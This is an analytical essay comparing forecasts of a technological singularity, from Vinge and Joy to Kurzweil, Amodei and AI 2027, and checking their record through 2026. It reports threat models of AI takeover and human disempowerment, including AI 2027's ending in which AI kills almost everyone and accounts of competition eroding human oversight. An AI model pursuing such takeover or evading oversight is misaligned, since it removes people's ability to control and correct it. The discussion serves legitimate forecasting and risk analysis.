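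The argument about dependence is incomplete. Shutting down the electricity supply would also kill many people, but power stations do not control anyone. People who depend on machines lose control of them only when they can no longer understand the machines' decisions well enough to correct them. Kaczynski predicts this, and Kurzweil expects much the same of superintelligent AI.

Joy also asked Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, and he seemed at peace with this. But if Kaczynski is right about drift, people lose control by getting used to each step, because no single step alarms them enough to make them stop.

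The argument about elite control assumes that voters and courts have little hold over large systems today. A reader who thinks they do have some hold can ask why they would lose it. Kaczynski answers that the elite will no longer need them, but he does not explain how this would change a government. Elite control and dependence on machines could also happen together, since an elite might become as dependent on its machines as everyone else.

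Vinge feared an elite of people whose intelligence had been increased by technology. He called this route to superhuman intelligence "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier than building AI. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but concluded that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign. Vinge's elite would also be harder to disempower than Kaczynski's, because other people could not easily take away its intelligence but might take away the machines that Kaczynski's elite controls.

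### When governments stop needing people

Vinge repeated Drexler's remark that, given all nanotechnology can do, governments might simply decide they no longer need citizens. Vinge made this remark as an aside about the world after the singularity. Kulveit and colleagues describe how something like it could happen during the run-up, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems.

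Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They consider this dependence at least as important as deliberate steering, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

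A government that needs taxes has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow it, and officials, who use some discretion in applying the rules. AI could provide the revenue, force and administration instead. The nearest existing comparison is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its citizens take less part in politics because it does not have to tax them, and it can use that income to keep elites and the army loyal.

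Norway is a counterexample, as it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government can have other income and still answer to its voters, at least if its institutions were already strong. However, Norway relies on Norwegian soldiers, officials and workers. A state that had automated all of them would depend on its people much less than any oil producer ever has.

Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so those that ruined their own communities tended to disappear. If AI systems create and spread ideas, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies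 now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

Competition drives the whole process, so it can reach its final result without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human soldiers and planners risks falling behind its rivals. In this account, there may be no identifiable moment when people stop directing events, which would make it impossible to date the end of the period before the singularity.

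*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption is open to question, because a collapse in household income would take away many of the customers who pay for AI, and angry voters might restrict it while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect companies that profit from AI to spend money influencing both governments and public opinion, but these efforts might fail.

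MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus more on speed. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. But once AI does as much research as people do, its effort grows fivefold each year even in their conservative scenario, or almost ten million times in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow physical experiments, and the projected growth still easily exceeds it.

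To show what this would mean for politics, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would think no faster than before, so it would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Vinge expected people to accept radical ideas quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people may instead become more stubborn, because they will be surrounded by AI that can argue persuasively for anything. Society might then ignore discoveries that ought to change its plans.

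Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry about governments that no longer need human cooperation. Even a dictator depends on supporters who can desert, but an automated army and bureaucracy could be completely loyal. They could also stay loyal, since people can store and copy an AI's values unchanged, so the regime might last for an extremely long time. Amodei shares this fear. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own.

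The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei's essay is short-sighted. The essay considers AI only up to the level of its "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as if progress would mostly stop there. This weakens its remedies more than its forecast of the period before a singularity, because taxes and laws work only while humans can enforce them.

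### Who gets the wealth, and who keeps the power

Some of the disagreement is about values. Moravec's long retirement and Kaczynski's life under a kind-hearted elite are almost the same future, in which people's needs are met and nothing they do is necessary. Moravec presents this as mostly good, while Kaczynski considers it a life without freedom. Amodei thinks people can find purpose without being the best at anything, if society stops tying self-worth to economic value. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls the need for meaning ultimately more important than the need for income, though he does not think policy can provide meaning directly.

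All of these forecasters expect AI to produce a great deal of wealth, but they disagree about how likely it is to be shared. Kurzweil expects society to spend enough of it to provide a generous safety net. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress would more than double average incomes, but they don't assume that everyone would benefit. If labour's share of total income shrinks, the gains go to the owners of capital and land, and ownership is already much more unequal than income.

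Amodei uses figures to show how unequal wealth could become. At his peak, John D. Rockefeller owned the equivalent of about 2% of America's yearly output, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk's fortune had reached about $700 billion by the time of Amodei's essay. If AI companies and their suppliers earned $3 trillion a year and had a market value of $30 trillion, some personal fortunes would be well into the trillions. In his later essay, Amodei fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" and proposes wage insurance and other support for employment. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

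Even if governments did all this, people could become richer and still lose most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. American consumers now account for around 70% of the country's spending. If their spending grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 20%, the top of the range Amodei thinks possible, they would spend 1.8 times as much after twenty years. But their share would have fallen to about 3%, so businesses would have little reason to care what they wanted.

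The deepest conflict is over whether people can use political power to make up for this loss of economic power. Moravec, Kurzweil and Amodei all rely on the state to support those without work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution makes people even more dependent on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. The state would need their work less for tax revenue, and it could threaten to stop paying them an income. The Cato Institute's reviewer makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil overlooks the risk that governments will use AI to watch and censor their people.

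This objection applies less to Amodei than to Kurzweil, because Amodei shares the worry behind it. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears. But he still treats taxation as a workable remedy, so he must think voters can get it enacted before they lose their leverage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why an early agreement would be easier. Before anyone knows who will control superintelligence, two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one rival has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Amodei similarly warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That is a good reason to accept the tax now, but it would no longer persuade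 the owners of AI if they had the automated surveillance and weapons he fears, because they would not need to be afraid of a mob.

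## How detailed are these predictions, and what detail do critics ask for?

Forecasters who agree that machines will take most jobs can still disagree about when it will happen, who will lose work first and how voters will respond. A prediction can be specific in at least six ways: it can give a date, a mechanism, an order of events, the people affected, the way institutions react, and an observation that would count against it. Many forecasts are specific in only some of these ways. Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs specifies the workers affected, a period ending in 2030 and a share of jobs that statisticians can check. Kaczynski's account of drift into dependence has a mechanism and an order of events but no date, and no particular event would show that he was wrong.

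### Five forecasts compared

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is by far the most detailed forecast of the run-up to a singularity. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI does more and more of the company's AI research. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable "stumbling agents". Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and a month later the company has an AI that programs better than the best humans. That autumn, a leak to the press forces a choice between slowing down and racing on, and the story splits into two endings. If OpenBrain races, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, humans survive, but a small committee holds enormous power.

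Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and based it on trends, war games and expert feedback. The table compares it with Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Joy's essay and Kurzweil's 2005 and 2024 books.

| | Vinge 1993 | Joy 2000 | Kurzweil 2005 | Kurzweil 2024 | Kokotajlo and colleagues 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Assemblers by about 2020, intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Turing test by 2029, singularity around 2045 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Month by month from mid-2025 |
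| Mechanism | Four routes, three of them dependent on faster hardware | Self-replication, and knowledge that small groups can use | Accelerating returns in many technologies | The same, with brains linked to computers | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Order of events | A few symptoms, then a sudden change | No fixed order | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics | Human-level AI, then merger with machines | A full sequence with two endings |
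| People affected | Workers outside a shrinking elite, then everyone | Everyone, or one region or genetic group | Everyone, with the rich getting new technology first | Workers whose jobs disappear, then everyone | Programmers, company staff, two rival powers, then everyone |
| Institutions | Competition defeats any ban | Companies press on, and people resist inspections | Regulation and defences, in outline | Safety nets and governance, in outline | Decisions by a company and two governments |
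| Evidence against | Hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s | None stated | No machine passes the test by 2029 | The same | The dated milestones do not arrive |

All five forecasts have dates and mechanisms, but the entries on institutions have little detail until 2025. One reason is that most of the earlier dates come from trends in computer hardware. Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then convinced him that it could continue for 30 years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030. A million is about 20 doublings, so he was assuming one every 18 months.

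Even if computing power grows steadily, the predicted date depends on how far computers are from matching the human brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another minority suspected that they might be short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, the first gap would close in about 15 years, around 2007, and the second in about 50, around 2042. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years.

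No similar curve exists for how a parliament or a trade union will react. *AI 2027* drew instead on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. Such exercises can reveal reactions that the organisers had not considered, but they still rely on players guessing what Beijing, for example, would do. Prediction was also easier in one respect, because most of the scenario takes place within three years of publication, whereas Kurzweil's 2005 book looked forty years ahead.

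Vinge did more than most to say what would count as evidence against his own forecast. In his 1998 replies to critics, he added to the signs he had given in 1993. He would bet against a singularity if engineers kept building very large systems with deterministic software. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, and people came to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms, he thought the singularity was probably coming. He also kept lasting technological unemployment as a sign, but he set no thresholds, so two people could disagree about whether the same unemployment figures counted.

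The clearest test of Kurzweil's predictions is his 2002 bet of $20,000 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a carefully specified Turing test by 2029. Losing would refute his date for human-level AI, but it would not settle much about his 2045 date for the singularity, because his definition of the singularity does not specify how much change it requires.

It is hard to know which details of a scenario matter. Nobody would call *AI 2027* wrong because the leading company has a different name. If AI becomes better than the best programmers two years late, *AI 2027* is wrong about the speed. It would be much more damaging if AI reached that level on time and AI research still didn't accelerate, because the scenario would then be wrong about the mechanism.

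### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that forecasts like these lead people to treat possibilities as facts. In his 2007 essay *If and Then*, he criticised arguments that begin with a technology that is only possible and conclude that people must deal with its consequences now. He called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", as quoted by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil in *AI going rogue?* (2026).

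For example, Joy writes in his essay that advances in computing seem to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. In the next sentence he moves from this possible robot to a whole species, writing that once such a robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot species".

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) also attacked how forecasters arrive at the "if". In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. Two measurements cannot support much of a forecast, since the rate in 2020 would be about 170 bits a minute if it rose by the same amount each year, but about 1.4 million if it multiplied by the same factor. Nordmann's own objection was that both calculations leave out the real obstacle, the exhausting concentration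 needed to send each bit.

His complaint about conditionals is strongest against people who forget how likely the condition is. People insure their houses without believing they will burn down, and a small chance of an engineered plague can likewise justify some spending on vaccines. How much spending it justifies depends on the size of the chance, so it is fair to ask Joy for an estimate. Joy quotes Leslie's 30% for human extinction in general, but gives no figure for the robot species.

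Nordmann is less convincing when he denies that technology is accelerating at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. The comparison is a fair reply to Kurzweil's claim that everything is speeding up, but most of the dangers do not depend on that claim, because a laboratory could make a dangerous virus even in a century of otherwise disappointing progress.

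In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two databases for papers on AI and existential risk (threats to the survival or future of humanity) and examined 81 of the papers closely. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions needed for it to happen.

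This demand is useful because meeting it means explaining the steps between a clever machine and a catastrophe. But the review left out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the argument takes place, and its search predates *AI 2027*, which describes a company, its data centres and its dealings with government at length. Bareis and colleagues also think the futures in this debate cannot be proved or disproved. That is true of a claim that AI may someday escape human control, but not of a milestone dated March 2027, which anyone can check once the date has passed.

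### Hanson's attempt to pin Vinge down

The economist Robin Hanson tried to get more detail from Vinge. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open email discussion followed for two weeks in September.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined several claims, including that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would exist and that nobody could predict the results. If the first two came true and the third did not, it is unclear whether there would have been no singularity or Vinge would have been wrong about what it was like. Without settling this, nobody can tell which outcome would refute him. Bostrom also saw a practical problem with the third claim, because if people can know nothing about the world after a singularity, they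 have no reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another.

Hanson's own objections were economic. A mind that works faster makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself make the economy grow faster from then on. Average intelligence test scores had risen for most of the century, and computers had made engineers far more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had also become harder.

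Max More doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in days or weeks, even if it appeared suddenly. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, most of whom would keep working at their usual pace. He expected a surge instead of a singularity. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved.

Another participant, Alexander Chislenko, suspected that forecasters always choose whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population and then energy use until growth slowed, then moved on to space travel and later computing power. Vinge agreed that people behave this way, but replied that computing has a plausible causal connection to superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to treat computing differently from energy or population, but the argument assumes that more computing power will produce more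 intelligence, which some other participants doubted.

In the exchange, Vinge replaced "unknowable" with the milder and more precise claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to that, but he wanted much more detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young enthusiast for the singularity, agreed that debate required "a specific model using challengeable assumptions", in a message that Hanson quoted on 11 September. Five days later Hanson had given up. He concluded, in words that Lorrey (1998) quoted in an email, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

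A model of this kind must do more than give a date or a list of symptoms. It should let someone who doubts an assumption change it and see what happens to the conclusion. Vinge did not supply such a model, and said that his two basic claims left the form of the world after a singularity "not at all specified or restricted". For planning, he distinguished only three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of progress in a decade comes much closer to what Hanson wanted, because a critic can dispute each of their growth rates separately.

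 For planning, Vinge distinguished only three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft one.

### Present problems and slow institutions

Other critics ask what the forecasts mean for people alive now. Mike Treder, then managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought that some intelligence-driven discontinuity was likely before 2100. But in *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) complained that people who want to hasten the singularity are tempted to ignore poverty, disease and climate change because they expect a superintelligence to fix them soon. He also doubted that a few very clever people could make the result safe if governments stayed out of their way.

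Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe, answered him on a blog. Treder's colleague James Hughes objected in the comments under Treder's article that far more people had learned of the singularity from Kurzweil than from the institute, and that most of these fans dismissed public policy on AI risks. Anissimov replied that people seriously devoted to the subject held more nuanced views than Kurzweil's, and that most of the institute's supporters did not oppose all regulation. One of the institute's interns had just given a talk on arms control and intelligence explosions.

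Anissimov was defending researchers, while Treder and Hughes were mostly describing fans. A year later, Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) reported that Anissimov was himself fed up with transhumanists who waited for technology to solve every problem. None of the three writers showed that interest in a singularity reduces work on poverty or disease. The complaint also applies poorly to Joy, who wanted scientists and governments to act at once.

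Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's 2024 book. Kurzweil is confident about dates, and even expects diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, when medicine would extend their lives by at least a year for every year that passes. Sarosiek finds far less in the book about who will control the technology or be able to afford it. She expects the rich to get brain enhancements first, which would widen the gap between classes, and fears that states or companies could use people's neural data to monitor them or influence their thoughts. When Cassandra, a sceptical character in the book, raises questions about control, Kurzweil treats them as technical problems.

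Kurzweil discusses lost jobs, safety nets and the need for better governance, but Sarosiek is right that he gives institutions much less attention than machines. Her argument that AI models lack common sense relies on studies from 2019 to 2024 and is now outdated. Her questions about ownership and access still matter, and they become more urgent if the models are better than she thought.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask for a different kind of detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage can proceed only so fast. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor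 expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

That figure is now more than two years old, but the distinction is still useful. Anyone forecasting mass unemployment has to explain both why machines will be able to do the work and why employers will reorganise quickly. Slow adoption offers much less protection against an engineered pathogen, because one group can release it without anyone else adopting anything. It also offers limited protection against the events in *AI 2027*, because the decisive research happens inside one company that is eager to use its own AI.

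### How detail changes the odds

Replying to critics who called his idea too vague, Vinge (2010) said in *The Technological Singularity* that people knew no more about the aftermath of a singularity than they had in 1993, because the most intelligent participants would be beyond human understanding. He called what the run-up might look like "a more tractable question" and said that perhaps people did know more about that.

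This is reasonable, since humans will still make most of the decisions before a singularity. It also means that a forecaster cannot defend a vague prediction about jobs or weapons in the 2020s by pointing out that nobody understands superintelligence. Vinge went on to describe several routes to a singularity but gave no separate dates or probabilities for them.

He might have answered that more detail would make him more likely to be wrong. Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

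0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%, even though every step is likely. With ten such steps it falls to 11%. A story can become more convincing as it becomes less likely, because each detail helps the reader to imagine it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher figure, although its outcome could not happen without the first.

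A danger that can arise in several ways behaves differently. If there are four independent routes to it, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or 34%. Someone could therefore doubt every particular story about a catastrophe and still think that some catastrophe was fairly likely. Vinge used this kind of reasoning in 2010, when he called the wide range of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest arguments for expecting it.

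The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent, because the number of routes matters only if they could fail for different reasons. Vinge described his routes as "concurrent and interacting", and three of the four he listed in 1993 depended largely on better hardware. Suppose that none of the four can succeed without some breakthrough, that the breakthrough has a 20% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 19%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%.

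The critics' demand for detail is still fair, but a longer story is a poor way to meet it. During Hanson's symposium, Mitchell Porter suggested listing the assumptions on which singularity scenarios differ and making a grid of all the combinations. A forecaster could then put a probability on each assumption and state what evidence would change it. *AI 2027* takes a small step in this direction with its two endings. A single storyline is easier to read, and readers may notice a problem in it that they would miss in a grid, but much of it is likely to be wrong.

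### If nobody can foresee the consequences

A 34% chance of some disaster gives a government reason to prepare, but does not show which research it should stop. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could know. His reply to Joy, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), argued that people can seldom judge where a technology will lead. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the American defence agency DARPA started the Arpanet to avoid buying more machines, but both succeeded because they let people share information. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to civil aviation. Joy wanted people to judge technologies in advance, but Dertouzos thought that even hindsight was little help, since people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society.

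Kurzweil also opposed giving up whole fields, but he rejected Dertouzos's argument. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that people do not need to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger if every college biotechnology laboratory could make self-replicating pathogens. He was right, because Dertouzos's examples show that inventors often miss the most important uses of their work, but not that they miss every serious harm. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not need to predict nuclear medicine to know that the bomb could destroy a city.

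Dertouzos answered that the ratio of good to evil uses of technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if that is true, it does not address Joy's worry about small groups. If the proportion of murderers stays the same but each can kill a million people instead of ten, the world is much more dangerous.

Dertouzos's argument also undermines his own position, because if nobody can judge the consequences of a technology, nobody can be confident that continuing with it will do more good than harm. He asked whether people should therefore stop all research, and answered with a story about an airline employee who told him that if he was fated to die by aircraft, a plane would find him in his bed. If taken seriously, that would be a reason to ignore every precaution. Joy, by contrast, concluded from unpredictability that people should be more careful with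 complex systems they do not understand, citing the resistant bacteria produced by the overuse of antibiotics.

Dertouzos accepted one limit, which was that people should remain "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", guided by feeling and faith as well as reason. That could work for a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but it would be a poor plan for a replicator that does nearly all its damage in the last few doublings. It also requires the foresight that he said people lack, though over a shorter period.

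Not knowing the consequences therefore doesn't by itself support either Joy or Dertouzos. It matters more which mistakes people could correct. Researchers can usually resume work they have stopped, but nobody can recall a dangerous design once it has spread. Stopping can also do permanent harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment the research would have produced.

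## How have the predictions fared so far?

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than any other forecaster of the singularity. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 (78%) entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years, and counted 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

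The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong was not satisfied with any of the existing ratings, so he asked volunteers to judge the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), they rated 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine of them volunteered directly to Armstrong, and a second group came through the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements.

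In the table, "correct" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the judgements they made.

| Predictions | Judges | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 172 for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |
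| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | about 24% | about 65% | about 10% |

### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil may have been generous because he was grading his own predictions. The volunteers may have been too harsh if they did not know how widely some technologies had spread. But much of the gap between their grades seems to come from the predictions' vague wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. He marked this correct, partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and a company sold a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and noted that one device could contain several processors.

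IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes how such loose readings make a prediction less informative. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. If being replaced by smartphones and pocket organisers counts as disappearing, computers had already disappeared when he spoke, and many people in the audience may have been carrying the replacements. Read that way, the prediction is true but means little more than that digital devices would get smaller and more popular.

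Kurzweil also thinks that being a few years late should hardly count against him, because his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He made a film in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose view of the future would then have been right. Kapor would win their bet, but Kurzweil has a point, since a forecaster who is wrong by four years is much more useful than one who says it will never happen. But lateness explains little of the difference in scores. If Kurzweil had counted as wrong the 12 predictions he excused as nearly due, he would still have given himself 78%, compared with the volunteers' 42%.

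The scores also depend on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting little change on local roads. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%.

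These percentages don't measure skill, because nobody collected comparable predictions from other people in 1999. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

In the 2019 results, all the volunteers agreed that five of Kurzweil's statements were simply false. All five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. The volunteers gave one of the best ratings to his prediction that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. Two of his failed predictions came true a few months late, when the 2020 pandemic, which he had not foreseen, moved most teaching and meetings online.

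### *AI 2027* after a year and a half

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers in their scenario so that people could check it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), giving each number a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In February 2026 the overall multiplier was about 0.65, and most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions were on pace.

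Progress was slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI has to fix real software problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84.

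Outsiders reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, which looked only at the predictions for mid-2025, found them about a month late. *AI 2027 tracker* followed 53 predictions until April 2026 and listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as "emerging" or too early to test. The tracker's author has no connection to the scenario's authors but calibrated some of the verdicts against the AI Futures Project's own grading, so the tracker is not a fully independent check.

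According to the tracker, risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before the scenario's AI was due to do so. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so the example may show only that AI improves faster at some things than at others.

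In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Some of that increase may come from a change in the sample, since the group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. It judged the section on coding in early 2026 very accurate, but the section on the middle of the year less so. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were not yet secure against sophisticated criminals. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey the group chose as its measure.

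In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A pace of 75% therefore does not mean that AI is progressing more slowly than they expected.

### AI's abilities in late 2026

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than *AI 2027* did, and were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with several groups' forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly.

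The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, but it reached 94% by September.

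AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI, although estimates of how much vary widely. As the August update reports, Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast. The research organisation METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered this an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up. In early tests on tasks whose results can be checked, the model Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions.

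These results make Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI look much more reasonable than it did to his early critics. After the 2019 assessment, some readers suspected that his predictions were usually right but ten years early, and others that change takes twice as long as he thinks. He made the 2029 prediction in 1999, so those corrections would move it to 2039 or 2059. The state of AI in 2026 gives little reason to apply either correction, though the state of virtual reality does.

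Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is harder to judge because his definition does not specify how broad a greater-than-human intelligence must be. Someone who counts superhuman mathematics could argue that he has already been proved right. The AI Futures Project uses a much stricter standard for human-level AI, which must at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, it still placed this in the future. It expects an "automated coder" to come first, one so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of its forecasters gives this a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, provided that nothing but technical difficulty slows progress.

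Another of Vinge's signs, a shift to unpredictable, biologically inspired software, is easier to check and has appeared. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, whose behaviour even their developers struggle to predict.

### Jobs

The best evidence on jobs comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, divides them into five groups, and follows employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

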